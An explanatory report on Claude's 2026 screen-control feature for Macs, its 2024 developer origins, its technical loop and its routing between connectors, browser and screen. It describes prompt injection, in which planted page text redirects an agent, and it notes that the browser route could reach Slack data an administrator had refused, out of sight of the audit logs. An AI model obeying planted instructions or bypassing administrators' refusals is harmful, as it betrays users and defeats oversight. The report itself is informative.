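# Claude's control of Mac computers through Claude Cowork and Claude Code, launched in March 2026

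## What Anthropic announced on 23 March 2026

Claude is a family of AI models from the American company Anthropic, and also the name of the chatbot through which most people use them. On 23 March 2026, Anthropic released a feature that lets Claude operate a subscriber's Mac roughly as its owner would. Claude takes screenshots to work out where things are, then moves the pointer, clicks and types. Anthropic calls this ability "computer use". Developers had been able to build on it since 2024, and the March release let paying customers turn it on for their own Macs. This report calls that narrower use "screen control".

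Anthropic added the feature to two existing products, Claude Cowork for general office work and Claude Code for software development. Both are agents, AI systems that take a goal from a person, plan the steps and carry them out with software tools, whereas a plain chatbot only answers in text. Agents usually reach other software through connectors, which are direct links to services such as Google Calendar or the workplace messaging app Slack. With a connector, Claude can request a calendar entry as data without viewing the calendar on screen. Many programs have no connector, and in its announcement, *Put Claude to work on your computer* (2026), Anthropic presented using the screen as the fallback for them.

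### Who could use it, and on what terms

Anthropic released screen control as a research preview, its label for a feature it releases early and expects to fail at times. Subscribers to two plans for individuals, Pro and Max, could use it, but organisations on the Team and Enterprise plans could not. In January, Simon Willison's *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general agent* (2026) had listed Pro at $20 a month and Max at $100 or $200. The feature worked only on Macs. Anthropic's post on X, which PetaPixel reproduced in *'Claude, Resize These Photos'* (2026), ended with "macOS only".

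The feature was off until the subscriber turned it on. Anthropic's post invited people to "enable" it, and Engadget, in *Claude Code and Cowork can now use your computer*, described what Claude does "when enabled". The announcement also promised "no setup required", which is slightly inconsistent with having to enable the feature. Anthropic later qualified that promise in its help page, *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork*, by adding "other than enablement".

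The Mac also had to be awake with the Claude desktop app open, because Claude clicks and types on the subscriber's own machine and a sleeping Mac has no live screen to click on. A phone was optional. The Verge listed pairing with the mobile app among the requirements, in a passage that beSpacific quoted in *Anthropic's Claude Code and Cowork can control your computer*, but Anthropic described pairing as a further step for people who want to send tasks from elsewhere.

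Anthropic wrote that computer use was "still early" compared with Claude's ability to write code or handle text, that complex tasks sometimes needed a second attempt, and that working through the screen was slower than a direct link. It advised people to start with apps they trusted and avoid using the feature with sensitive data. Claude would ask permission before using a new app, some apps were off-limits from the start, and users could stop Claude at any time.

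One of the dangers Anthropic named was prompt injection, an attack in which someone plants text or images in material that an agent will read, such as a web page or an email, so that the agent obeys the planted instructions instead of its user. A language model receives its user's request and the contents of the web page as the same sort of input, and it can mistake one for the other. An agent that controls a mouse and keyboard can then act on the mistake. Anthropic said that its system scans the model's activations, the internal numbers a model computes as it works, for signs of such an attack. It published no figures with the announcement on how often the scan succeeds.

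Nearly all of the most-liked comments under MacRumors' launch report, *Anthropic's Claude AI Can Now Use Your Mac While You're Away* (2026), were hostile. One reader called the feature "a virus you pay for".

### The demonstrations

Anthropic's launch video showed Claude doing small office tasks for people who needed to be elsewhere. In the scene that most reports mentioned, a user who is running late for a meeting asks Claude to export a pitch deck (the slides for a sales or funding presentation) as a PDF and attach it to the meeting invitation. Claude does so, according to CNBC's description, which OODA Loop carried in *Anthropic says Claude can now use your computer to finish tasks*. MacRumors noted that the user is away from the Mac throughout.

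The example is well chosen. The request is one sentence long, but it involves two programs, because the slides must be exported from one as a PDF and then added to a calendar entry in the other. These steps have to be done on the Mac. A chatbot on the phone could explain how to export a PDF, but that wouldn't help someone on the way to the meeting.

*Anthropic Lets Claude Use Personal Computers to Complete Tasks*, from PYMNTS, describes a second scene, in which someone has dinner plans and dozens of photographs to process. PetaPixel reported that Claude is to resize the pictures to 1200 pixels and add a logo to each. PetaPixel found this kind of repetitive editing laborious, but noted that Photoshop already has shortcuts for it. The photographer could request the edits by text message and leave, which was newer than the editing itself.

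Anthropic gave more examples in its written announcement. Claude could prepare a morning briefing while its user was on the train, or keep a 3D printing project on track. For programmers, it could change code in an IDE (the editor in which they write and run software), test the result and open a pull request, which is a formal proposal to merge the change into a shared project. Anthropic also suggested having Claude check email every morning. Claude can do this through an email connector without using the screen, and Cowork had offered scheduled tasks since 25 February.

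All of this is promotional material. The video shows that Claude could complete such a task at least once, under conditions Anthropic chose. Tests are needed to measure how often the same request would fail on someone else's cluttered Mac.

### Claude Code and Claude Cowork

Anthropic first released Claude Code, the older of the two products, in February 2025 as a tool for programmers to use from the terminal, a window where users type commands. Claude Code reads the files of a software project, edits them, runs commands and checks the results. Anthropic later added a version with ordinary windows and buttons to the Claude desktop app.

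Claude Code's design does not confine it to programming. Because it can run commands, it can also rename a thousand files or extract the figures from a folder of invoices. Anthropic wrote in *Cowork* (2026), the post that introduced the newer product, that developers had begun with code and "then quickly began using it for almost everything else". Willison had for some time called Claude Code a "general agent" disguised as a developer tool. On this view, it lacked an interface for people who do not use a terminal.

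Anthropic released Cowork on 12 January 2026 in the Claude desktop app for macOS, at first only for Max subscribers. Anthropic built it on the same foundations as Claude Code. The user gives Claude access to a chosen folder and sets a task. Claude makes a plan, works through it and reports its progress, and the user can queue more tasks in the meantime. Anthropic's examples were sorting and renaming files in a messy downloads folder, turning screenshots into a spreadsheet of expenses, and drafting a report from scattered notes. The two products differ mainly in their surroundings and their users, since Claude Code is meant for people who can read code and judge a command, and Cowork for people who want a finished document.

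They also differed in where the work took place. At launch, Cowork ran in an isolated virtual machine, according to Anthropic's *Release notes*. A virtual machine is a simulated computer that runs as a program inside the real one, with its own operating system and disk. Software inside it can reach only what the real machine shares with it, which for Cowork meant the chosen folder and any connections the user had allowed. A bad command could still ruin the contents of that folder, and Anthropic warned that Claude might delete files if it misread an instruction.

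Screen control changed this arrangement, because Claude cannot click a button in the user's own copy of a program from inside a simulated computer. It has to act on the real desktop. Anthropic has since stated on its help page that computer use has "no sandbox between Claude and your applications", where a sandbox is a walled-off space like that simulated computer. Subscribers used to Cowork working in one folder were therefore turning on a feature with much wider access, even though it appeared in the same app.

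Connectors remained the preferred route in both products. Many of them follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. MCP standardizes how tools are described to an AI model and how the model calls them, so a developer can write a link to a service once and any compatible AI product can use it. VentureBeat compared it to a USB-C port. The program on the tool's side of the connection is called an MCP server, even when it runs on the user's laptop.

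### The order of releases

Screen control came in the middle of a run of related releases, which are easy to confuse. All the dates are in 2026.

- 12 January: Claude Cowork, for Max subscribers on macOS.
- 17 March: Dispatch, a single continuing conversation through which a phone can give tasks to Claude on a desktop computer.
- 19 March: Channels, which passes messages from chat apps such as Telegram and Discord into a running Claude Code session.
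- 23 March: screen control in Cowork and in the desktop version of Claude Code, on macOS.
- 30 March: screen control in the command-line version of Claude Code, on macOS.
- 3 April: screen control in the Windows desktop app.

Anthropic announced Channels on 19 March, though some published accounts give 20 March. Anthropic's change log for Claude Code lists the feature under version 2.1.80, dated 19 March. MacStories, in *First Look*, reported that the announcement had come "late yesterday", and a second MacStories article, already online on 20 March, placed it "last night". The 20 March date comes from VentureBeat, which wrote that Anthropic had announced Channels "today". An evening announcement that most people read about the next morning would explain the difference.

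Anthropic named Claude Code in its announcements of both 23 and 30 March. The first covered Claude Code in the desktop app, according to a CNET summary that Ben's Bites carried in *Anthropic rolls out a computer use feature for Claude Cowork*. The second brought the feature to the terminal. There it is a built-in MCP server that the user must enable, and it requires version 2.1.85 or later, as The Tech Outlook explained in *Computer use feature now available in Claude Code CLI* (2026). Anthropic's change log dates that version 26 March, so users had the software four days before the company announced the terminal feature.

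Anthropic's examples for the terminal version were mostly about testing software on screen. Claude could write a small Mac app, launch it and click through every control to see whether it worked. Or a programmer could mention that a dialog box was cut off in small windows, and Claude would resize the window until the fault appeared, take a screenshot, correct the code and look again.

Windows users got computer control eleven days after Mac users, although Cowork had run on Windows since 10 February and Anthropic had described that version as fully equal to the Mac one. The Decoder, in *Claude Code and Cowork now let Anthropic's AI take control* (2026), first reported the feature as limited to macOS, then added a note on 3 April that Pro and Max subscribers could use it in the Windows app.

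### Later changes to the announcement

Anthropic has edited its announcement since March without changing the date at the top. The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic's Claude can now use your computer to finish tasks* (2026), which followed the original closely, preserves the launch-day wording that computer use was "supported on macOS only". By June, Anthropic had changed this passage to "macOS and Windows", and by November it had also added subscribers to Ultra, a plan absent from the March terms. Windows users did not have the feature at launch, although the page, still dated 23 March 2026, now suggests they did. Reports written that week are therefore more reliable on the launch. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic's Claude gets computer use capabilities in preview* (2026), for example, reported on launch day that the feature was unavailable on Windows and Linux.

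The same caution applies to Anthropic's help page, which the company updates to describe the current product. In November 2026, the page listed computer use as a beta for Pro, Max and Ultra subscribers on macOS and Windows. The Mac still had to be awake with the app open. Cowork had left its research preview on 9 April, and in September Anthropic began to merge it into ordinary conversations with Claude. Team and Enterprise customers had been able to use Cowork since January but still could not use screen control.

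## The 2024 developer beta and the steps to a consumer feature

Anthropic first released computer use on 22 October 2024, seventeen months before the Mac feature, and offered it only to software developers. They used it through Anthropic's API, which let their programs send requests to Claude, or through Amazon's and Google's cloud services. Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) described it as experimental and "at times cumbersome and error-prone". Early users, including Asana, Canva and DoorDash, gave it tasks that took dozens and sometimes hundreds of steps. Replit used it to check apps while its coding agent was still building them.

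Anthropic supplied the model, and the developer had to supply everything else. On the day of release, Willison (2024) wrote in *Initial explorations of Anthropic's new Computer Use capability*, "You provide the computer."

### The screenshot-and-action loop

Claude runs on a remote server and has no direct link to the desktop it operates. A program written or adapted by the developer sits between the two and does the physical work. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the reference page for developers, calls the cycle the agent loop:

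1. The program sends Claude the user's request, for example to save a picture of a cat to the desktop, along with the set of actions Claude may ask for.
2. Claude asks for a screenshot. The program captures the screen and sends the image.
3. Claude chooses an action and returns it as structured text, with coordinates for a mouse movement or a string of characters for typing.
4. The program performs the action on the machine and sends back the result, usually with a new screenshot.
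5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until Claude replies in ordinary text without asking for an action, or until the program reaches a limit the developer has set on the number of rounds.

Coordinates give a point's distance in pixels from the left and top edges of the screenshot. *The Dawn of GUI Agent* (Hu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2024) reproduces the original specification, which has ten actions for moving the pointer, clicking in several ways, dragging, typing, pressing keys, reading the pointer's position and taking a screenshot. A click normally took two actions, because Claude first moved the pointer and then clicked at its current position.

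The ten actions did not include scrolling. When the researchers asked for a song from a chart further down a page in Apple Music, Claude repeatedly pressed Page Down and took a screenshot until the chart appeared. On the Fox Sports website, Claude had to scroll down a side panel to find Formula 1, but it opened the account page instead and ran into a login prompt. The current version of the tool has 17 actions, including scrolling, waiting and zooming in on part of the screen.

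Claude keeps no memory between requests, so the program sends the conversation again each time with the latest screenshot added. In slightly simplified notation, Hu and colleagues describe the action at step *t* as

a(t) = f(u, I(t), H(t−1)),

where *f* is the model, *u* is the user's instruction, I(t) is the current screenshot and H(t−1) is the collection of earlier ones. That collection grows quickly. Anthropic puts a screenshot at roughly 1,000 to 1,800 tokens, the units in which it measures and bills what a model reads. A program that keeps every image from a fifty-screenshot task therefore ends up sending 50,000 to 90,000 tokens of pictures with a single request.

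Claude does not have to take a screenshot after every action. Hu and colleagues observed that it took one only when it reasoned that it needed one, which saved time and money. But Claude can then carry on after a click that did nothing. Anthropic warns developers about this on its reference page and suggests instructing Claude to take a screenshot after each step and confirm the result before moving on. Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* compares the series of screenshots to a flipbook and notes that Claude can still miss a notification that appears and vanishes between two of them.

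In the current version, Claude often returns several actions at once, such as a click, typing and a screenshot. The program must run them in order and stop at the first failure. If it kept going after a failed click on a search box, the text would go into whatever had keyboard focus.

Anthropic published a demonstration that developers could build on. It ran in Docker, software that keeps a program and everything it needs in an isolated container. Willison started it with one command and got a Linux desktop with a chat panel beside it. On the first attempt, Claude went to his website and searched for pelicans. It then compiled and ran some small programs, but failed at a Sudoku.

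### How Anthropic trained the skill

The loop depends on Claude locating the right point on a screenshot. According to Willison, earlier models from Anthropic and OpenAI could not give coordinates on a screenshot, so they could not reliably direct a mouse. Anthropic wrote that it trained Claude to count how many pixels the pointer had to move, horizontally and vertically, to reach its target. It called accurate counting "critical" and compared the difficulty to the trouble models have counting the A's in "banana".

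Anthropic trained Claude on only a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, and gave it no internet access during training for safety reasons. The company said it was surprised by how quickly the skill carried over to other software, and by Claude's habit of correcting itself and trying again when it got stuck. Anthropic's account doesn't include the amount of data or training time, and the company also credits Claude's existing skills, so it is hard to tell how much training on these programs contributed.

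The model's general skill with buttons and menus mattered for the later Mac feature because it could be tried on any Mac app without new training for each one. Anthropic described the change as making "the model fit the tools". Until then, developers had built special tools to fit the model.

Claude could not yet use a computer reliably. While Anthropic was recording its launch demonstrations, Claude clicked the wrong thing and stopped a long screen recording, losing all the footage. In another session, it left a coding task to look at photographs of Yellowstone National Park.

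### What Anthropic told developers to guard against

Anthropic warned in the beta's red caution box, which Willison copied, that Claude would sometimes follow commands it found on a web page or in an image, even against the user's instructions. It advised developers to keep Claude away from sensitive data and actions. In its announcement, it also recommended starting with low-risk tasks.

Anthropic's current reference page gives four precautions:

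- run Claude in a dedicated virtual machine or container with as few privileges as possible;
- keep sensitive data, such as login details, away from it;
- restrict its internet access to a list of approved sites;
- ask a person to confirm anything with real consequences, such as a payment or the acceptance of terms of service.

The listed precautions work mainly by limiting what Claude can access. If the machine holds no passwords and can reach only a few websites, even a serious mistake by Claude does little damage. Human confirmation is a weaker safeguard because it works only if people read what they are approving. The page also tells developers who build computer use into their own products to inform users of the risks and get their consent first.

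Anthropic built classifiers, programs that sort activity into categories, to detect when someone was using the feature and whether harm was occurring. With the US elections two weeks away, it monitored election-related requests. It also steered Claude away from posting on social media, registering web domains and dealing with government websites.

Anthropic gave a safety reason for releasing such an unfinished ability. Its policy ties the safeguards a model needs to how dangerous the model is, and the 2024 model needed only those of AI Safety Level 2. Anthropic argued that it was better to face the problems of computer use at that stage than to first add the ability to a model that posed catastrophic risks. That is a reasonable argument for an early trial among developers who can isolate the machine, but it is much less helpful in deciding when the ability is suitable for an ordinary person's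 own computer.

### From Claude's pixels to the Mac's

Models accept images only up to a certain size, and modern displays have far more pixels. In October 2024 Anthropic recommended screenshots no larger than 1024 by 768 or 1280 by 800 pixels. A developer could set the simulated desktop to one of those resolutions. On a real Mac, the program has to shrink each screenshot before sending it, then convert Claude's coordinates back to the display's full resolution.

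Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI*, the guide to screen control in the command-line version of Claude Code, gives figures for a 16-inch MacBook Pro. Its screen is 3456 pixels wide and 2234 high, and Claude Code reduces the screenshot to roughly 1372 by 887. The scale factor is

3456 / 1372 ≈ 2.52,

and the heights give the same result. To find a point on the screen, the program multiplies both of Claude's coordinates by this factor. If Claude asks for a click at (686, 400) in the small image, the target on the full screen is about (1728, 1008).

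Mistakes grow by the same factor. When Claude is 5 pixels off in the image it sees, the click lands 5 × 2.52 ≈ 13 pixels off on the real screen. A vertical error of that size from the centre of a button 24 pixels tall misses the button, because its top and bottom edges are only 12 pixels from the centre.

Screenshots on Apple's high-resolution Retina displays have twice the resolution of the coordinates that macOS uses for the pointer, so the program also has to halve the numbers. The click in the example should go to (864, 504). If the programmer forgets this step, the pointer goes to x = 1728, which is the right-hand edge of the 1728-unit-wide desktop instead of the middle.

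Faults in the program and errors by Claude therefore look different. Anthropic tells developers that clicks that always miss in the same direction usually mean the program has not scaled the coordinates. Clicks that land in the right area but miss the target suggest that the target is very small or that detail was lost when the program shrank or distorted the image. On the MacBook, the image is shrunk by a factor of 2.52 in each dimension, so each pixel Claude receives covers about 6.3 pixels on the screen, and small text can become unreadable.

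For its older models, Anthropic's sample code computes the reduction as

scale = min(1, 1568 / longest side, √(1,150,000 / total pixels)).

For the same MacBook, this formula gives an image of 1333 by 862, slightly smaller than the one Anthropic documents for Claude Code, so the formula and Claude Code evidently use slightly different limits. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released in April 2026, and later models accept considerably larger images. With these models, a developer could bring the factor for this screen below 1.5, so a 5-pixel error would shift the click by about 7 pixels.

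Claude Code users don't see this arithmetic. The program shrinks screenshots automatically and has no setting for their size. If Claude can't read something, the guide advises making the text or controls larger in the app Claude is using.

### From a developer's container to the user's browser

The 2024 interface did not restrict Claude to Linux, but Anthropic's demonstration could control only the Linux desktop inside its own container. Hu and colleagues wanted to test Claude on Windows and macOS, so they wrote a replacement that carried out Claude's actions through PyAutoGUI, a software library that controls the mouse and keyboard on both systems. In November 2024 they reported that Claude had completed 16 of 20 tasks, including forwarding an email in Outlook, copying prices from Amazon into Excel and installing an app from the App Store. They had chosen the tasks themselves and judged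 the results by eye, so this is weak evidence of reliability, but it shows that Claude could operate a Mac sixteen months before Anthropic offered this to subscribers.

Technical possibility was therefore not what subscribers were waiting for. They needed somebody to write the program, keep it working and decide how far it could reach into their computers. Anthropic took on that job in stages:

| Release | Who supplied the program | Where Claude acted |
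|---|---|---|
| Computer use beta, October 2024 | The developer | A machine of the developer's choosing |
| Claude in Chrome, August 2025 | Anthropic | The user's own browser |
| Claude Cowork, January 2026 | Anthropic | A virtual machine on the user's Mac, with access to a chosen folder |
| Screen control, March 2026 | Anthropic | The user's own desktop |

Anthropic launched Claude in Chrome, an extension for Google's browser, on 26 August 2025 for 1,000 subscribers to the Max plan. As SiliconANGLE reported in *Anthropic pilots experimental Claude AI plugin that can take control of Chrome* (2025), the company kept the pilot small to develop better security practices before expanding access. According to the *Claude in Chrome Release Notes*, Anthropic let in 10,000 Max subscribers on 16 September and the rest of the waiting list on 29 September. All Max subscribers got access on 24 November,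 and all paying customers, including those on Team and Enterprise plans, got it on 18 December.

The extension removed most of the isolation that Anthropic recommended to developers. A container starts with no accounts, but the extension lets Claude use the existing logins in a person's browser, which usually include email, banking and work systems. Those logins also make the extension useful, because Claude can reach internal dashboards and supplier portals that have no connector. Claude could still act only on web pages, so it could not open a photo editor or calendar app on the same computer.

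During the same four months, Anthropic added features that would later appear on the Mac. From September, Claude could notify users when it finished a task or needed permission. In November, users became able to schedule tasks and to approve a whole plan once so that Claude could carry it out without further questions. The December update let people start a task in the Claude desktop app and have Claude do the browser part in Chrome. It also linked the extension to Claude Code, so Claude could write a web page in the terminal and then test it in the browser. Anthropic was getting customers used to handing over a task and leaving it before Claude could control anything outside the browser.

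After the Mac launch, Anthropic made the Claude in Chrome extension generally available on all paid plans in August 2026, as announced in *Claude in Chrome is generally available*. By default, a classifier now compares each action with the user's request before Claude takes it. Users can switch this off if they prefer to approve actions themselves. Another post, *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork*, describes how the panel that users open beside a web page became part of Cowork.

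Cowork, released in January 2026, ran its work in a virtual machine, which restored some of the isolation. Anthropic suggested pairing it with the Chrome extension for tasks that needed a browser. A subscriber with both could have Claude read and edit files and use connectors and websites. Claude still couldn't use ordinary Mac programs that had no connector.

### The Vercept acquisition

On 25 February 2026, twenty-six days before it released screen control, Anthropic announced that it had bought Vercept, a Seattle startup that made an agent for operating computers. Anthropic (2026) wrote that Vercept was founded on the idea that making AI useful for complex tasks required solving "hard perception and interaction problems", that is, working out what is on a screen and acting on it correctly. Three co-founders, Kiana Ehsani, Luca Weihs and Ross Girshick, joined Anthropic with their team.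 The Decoder's *Anthropic acquires Vercept to give Claude sharper eyes* reported that the price was undisclosed.

Accounts differ on where Vercept's product, Vy, ran. OODA Loop's *Anthropic acquires computer-use AI startup Vercept* described an agent in the cloud that could operate a remote MacBook. The Decoder wrote that the company's AI worked directly on the user's machine, and GeekWire's *Anthropic acquires Vercept in early exit* called Vy a desktop application. Vercept may have offered both. Either way, the team Anthropic was buying had already built a consumer product like the one Anthropic was about to release. The team told users that Vy would close in 30 days and encouraged them to try Claude instead. OODA Loop gave the closing date as 25 March, two days after screen control came out.

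There is only weak evidence, apart from the suggestive timing, that screen control is Vy under a new name. Anthropic wrote about the team's expertise and did not mention reusing its software. Less than four weeks is also a short time to rebuild one company's product inside another's. Claude had also become better at desktop tasks before the deal. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 17 February, and in the Vercept announcement it reported that its Sonnet models had risen from under 15% in late 2024 to 72.5% on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks. Vercept's engineers may well have helped with the last weeks of work on the Mac feature, and they had more time to influence what came afterwards.

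### On the subscriber's own Mac

The most obvious change for users in March 2026 was a much simpler setup. Willison had needed an API key, Docker and a terminal in 2024, while a Cowork subscriber only had to install the Claude app and turn on a setting. "Download the app and it uses what's already on your machine," Anthropic spokesman Ryan Donegan told reporters, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic's Claude can now control your Mac*.

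The loop stayed the same, but Anthropic's program now performed the clicks instead of the developer's. Any check on an action has to happen in the program that performs the clicks, because it receives each of Claude's requests before anything happens on the machine. A developer who doesn't trust Claude with payments can write a few lines of code that stop every purchase and ask a person first. A subscriber cannot rewrite the Mac app and so depends on the checks and settings Anthropic built into it, such as the request for permission before Claude uses a new application.

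Moving to the user's own machine also removed the first precaution on the developers' list. If Claude ruins a container, the developer can delete it and start another. A Mac holds its owner's documents, messages and saved passwords, and some mistakes there, such as sending an email to the wrong person, can't be undone. The guide to the command-line version warns that "the trust boundary", the limit on what Claude can affect, is different for computer control than for Claude Code's sandboxed tool for running commands.

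The other precautions on the list remain in a weaker form, as permission requests and advice to avoid sensitive data. Developers can follow that advice by never putting such data on the machine, but subscribers have to keep it off the screen while Claude works on a computer that contains a lot of it.

Consumers got the feature while Anthropic still classed the underlying tool as a beta. Developers had to mark every computer-use request as beta until a version whose name includes the date 1 August 2026, more than four months after the Mac launch.

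## How Claude chooses between connectors, the browser and the screen

Screen control is the last thing Claude tries. At launch, Anthropic wrote that Claude would reach for "the most precise tool first", beginning with connectors. Anthropic now gives this order for Cowork on its help page:

1. If the user has a connector for the service, such as Gmail or Slack, Claude uses it.
2. Without a connector, Claude works on the service's website, either in a browser built into the Claude desktop app or in the user's own Chrome.
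3. If neither will do, Claude uses screen control.

According to the page, Claude "may" use the browser and "typically" picks the fastest method, so the list describes Claude's usual behaviour but doesn't guarantee it. Anthropic reinforces the order by restricting what screen control can do inside browsers and terminals, which pushes Claude towards the tools made for them. The order also depends on what users have set up. If someone hasn't linked Slack to Claude, for example, Claude starts Slack tasks at the second step.

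Claude Code's order is longer because Claude Code can run commands on the user's machine. Anthropic's *Desktop application*, the guide to the desktop version, lists connectors and other MCP servers first, then shell commands, which Claude runs through a program called Bash, and then the Claude in Chrome extension if the user has set it up. Screen control is again last, and Anthropic calls it the "broadest and slowest" option. If a task needs the screen while screen control is off, the desktop version tells the user that turning it on would help.

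### Data, page structure and pixels

A connector returns labeled data. When a program requests messages from Slack, each one arrives with separate fields for the author's ID, the text and the time, so Claude doesn't have to work out where one message ends and the next begins. If the request fails, Slack returns a named error such as "channel_not_found".

In a browser, Claude can use the accessibility tree, a text outline of the page's buttons, links and fields that screen-reading software for blind people also uses. Anthropic's *Browser use tool*, a reference page for developers who build their own browser agents, describes how this works. The developer's program labels each element, so a search button might appear as "ref_4", and Claude asks for a click on that label. The click still works if the button has moved, and reading the tree often uses fewer tokens than a screenshot.

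The tree often lacks useful entries for drawings on a canvas, remote desktops shown inside a page, and long lists that load only the items near the current scroll position. In these cases, Claude has to use screenshots and coordinates even in the browser. Labels expire when the page changes substantially, so Claude must then read the page again.

On the desktop, Anthropic's computer-use tool relies only on screenshots and coordinates. If a banner loads after the screenshot and pushes a button down 60 pixels, Claude's click lands on whatever is now at the button's old position. If a pop-up opens over the button, the pop-up receives the click. The Mac shows no error message in either case because it clicked where Claude asked, so Claude has to notice the mistake from the next screenshot.

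### A week of Slack messages, by four routes

Suppose a user wants last week's messages from one Slack channel in a spreadsheet. The channel has 240 messages from eight people, and twelve of them have threaded replies. Claude can write the spreadsheet as a file whether it uses a connector, the browser or the screen, so the three options differ mainly in how Claude collects the messages. The counts below are illustrative.

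| Route | Steps to collect the messages | What Claude works from | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connector | About 24 calls | Labelled data | Stopping before the last page |
| Shell command | One script, making similar requests | Labelled data, saved directly | A missing or restricted access token |
| Browser | About 52 actions | Page text | A login page, or messages not yet loaded |
| Screen | At least 86 actions | Screenshots | Skipped or misread messages |

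With the connector, Claude first searches for the channel and then reads its messages. PromptArmor, a security company, lists separate tools for searching channels, reading a channel, reading a thread and looking up a user's profile in *Slack Connector Risk*. Slack's reference page for fetching messages directly, *conversations.history method*, gives a default of 100 messages per request. If the connector uses the same page size, Claude needs one search, three channel reads and twelve thread reads, plus up to eight profile lookups to turn author IDs into names, for a total of up to 24 calls. Slack allows at least 50 thread reads a minute, so its limits would not slow this task.

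The most likely mistakes are omissions. Slack returns the newest messages first, with a marker that shows whether there are more. If Claude overlooks the marker, the spreadsheet will contain only the last 100 messages and lack the start of the week, though it may still look finished. Claude can also miss replies in threads, because it has to fetch them separately.

Dates can also cause mistakes, because Slack gives times as seconds since the start of 1970. A message in Slack's example has the time 1512085950, which is 23:52 on 30 November 2017 in London but already 1 December in Berlin. A week that starts at midnight in the wrong time zone will wrongly include some messages and leave out others.

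Claude Code can instead write a script that makes similar requests and saves the results. The script copies each message into the file exactly, whereas with the connector, Claude normally reads the messages and writes them out again, and could shorten or drop one. But the script needs an access token, a kind of password for programs, with permission to read the channel. If the token belongs to a new commercial app distributed outside Slack's marketplace, Slack limits it to one request a minute and 15 messages per request, so 240 messages would take 16 requests and about 15 minutes. An app that a company builds for its own use doesn't have this restriction.

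In the browser, Claude opens Slack's website, selects the channel and goes to the start of the week. If it reads 40 messages at a time, with an overlap of five so that it skips none, it needs seven readings and six scrolls. Opening, reading and closing twelve threads adds 36 actions, for a total of 52.

Anthropic's *Use Claude Code with Chrome* lists several things that can interrupt Claude's work in the browser. Claude stops at a login page or a CAPTCHA (a test meant to keep out automated programs) and asks the user to deal with it. A dialog box can block its commands until someone dismisses it, and the extension can lose its connection during a long session. Anthropic also warns that pages that run a lot of JavaScript code may need a moment to load. If Claude reads a channel before all the messages have loaded, it could wrongly conclude that the week was quiet.

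To use the screen route, Claude needs Slack's Mac app, because screen control lets it view browsers but not operate them. If twelve messages fit in a screenshot and Claude keeps an overlap of two, it needs 24 screenshots and 23 scrolls. Opening the app, finding the channel and going back to Monday take at least three actions, and the threads again take 36. The total is at least 86 actions before any corrections. The 36 screenshots of messages and threads alone use roughly 36,000 to 65,000 tokens, based on the figures Anthropic gives developers.

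More can also go wrong here. If Claude scrolls slightly too far, it skips messages without leaving a visible gap. A new message can shift the list between a screenshot and a click. Claude may misread a name or number in small text, and it has to click "show more" before it can copy the hidden part of a long message.

Anthropic says that fetching messages through the Slack connector takes seconds, while going through the screen takes "much longer and is more error-prone". The step counts support the claim about speed, and it is reasonable to expect more errors from more steps and less exact information. But Anthropic gives no timings or error rates for each route, so the size of the difference is unclear.

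### What only the screen can reach

Anthropic's examples of what is left for screen control are native apps, simulators, hardware control panels and proprietary tools without an API. A hardware control panel might be the program that came with an audio interface or a 3D printer, which its maker designed for a person to use. Companies also have old internal programs without an API.

Some things in these categories don't need the screen. An internal dashboard, for example, is often a website, which Claude can use through the browser. Many Mac apps also accept commands in AppleScript, Apple's language for automating programs, and Claude Code can send those from the shell. If the pitch deck in Anthropic's launch video had been a Keynote file, Claude Code could have exported it as a PDF without clicking anything. At launch, Cowork could not send commands to the user's copy of Keynote because it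 ran them inside a virtual machine.

The number of tasks that require screen control also falls as Anthropic adds tools. When Claude works from the terminal, it uses screen control to test an iPhone app in Apple's iOS Simulator. In the desktop version of Claude Code, Anthropic has since added a simulator pane that works even with screen control turned off.

### The most precise route is not always the safest

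Anthropic justifies this order by citing speed and reliability. VentureBeat described it as a trade-off between reliability and reach, which is right if reach means the number of programs Claude can use. But within one service, a connector usually gives Claude access to much more data than a window does. According to Slack, a program with a user's token and the right permissions can read every private conversation the user belongs to and every public channel, including channels the user never joined. It can request up to 999 messages at once.

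This matters when Claude misunderstands a request. If a user asks it to collect messages about a client, it might also search private conversations and put them in a spreadsheet that the user then shares. Claude could do this in seconds through the connector. If it used the screen instead, a user who was watching would see it open the wrong conversation and could stop it, although many people will use this feature so that they don't have to watch.

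The advantage of using the screen is mostly that it is slow. Once the user lets Claude control the Slack app, Claude can open any conversation there and send messages. A connector can in principle be safer, because Slack has separate permissions for reading and sending, and a connector with only permission to read could not post a message. Claude's Slack connector isn't designed to offer that protection, since PromptArmor lists a tool for sending messages among the connector's functions. Screenshots also create a privacy problem, because they include everything visible in the approved apps, whether or not the task needs it.

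The connector is still the better choice for the weekly spreadsheet because the user wants a lot of data and the most likely problem is missing messages. If the user only has a question about one message already open, a screenshot would give Claude much less access than the connector.

Anthropic's published order also creates a difficulty for employers, because it treats a connector they have refused the same way as one that doesn't exist. Slack, for example, lets administrators approve or refuse apps that use its MCP server and audit the logs of MCP activity. If an administrator refuses the connector, Claude's next option is the browser, where it could read the same messages through an employee's login. That reading would not appear in the MCP logs.

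### The built-in browser of August 2026

When Anthropic launched screen control, the browser step in Cowork used the user's own Chrome with the Claude extension. Anthropic added a browser to the desktop app on 26 August 2026, according to its announcement, *Claude Cowork gets a built-in browser*. The browser opens in a panel beside the task, where Claude can fill in forms or copy figures from a website while the user does something else. Anthropic had given the desktop version of Claude Code a similar browser about six weeks earlier.

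The new browser made the middle step available to people who don't use Chrome or don't want to install an extension. Unlike the user's own Chrome, the built-in browser starts without existing logins, tabs or bookmarks. For the Slack task, the user could log in only to Slack in that browser. Claude would have the same access to Slack as before, but if a message contained a planted instruction to open the user's email, Claude could not get into the account through that browser.

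Users can undo this separation. Anthropic's *Use the built-in browser in Claude Cowork* explains that Claude keeps any login the user makes in that browser for later sessions on the same computer. Users can also import cookies, the small files that keep a browser logged in to a site, from Chrome, Firefox and some other browsers. Safari users on a Mac have to log in by hand.

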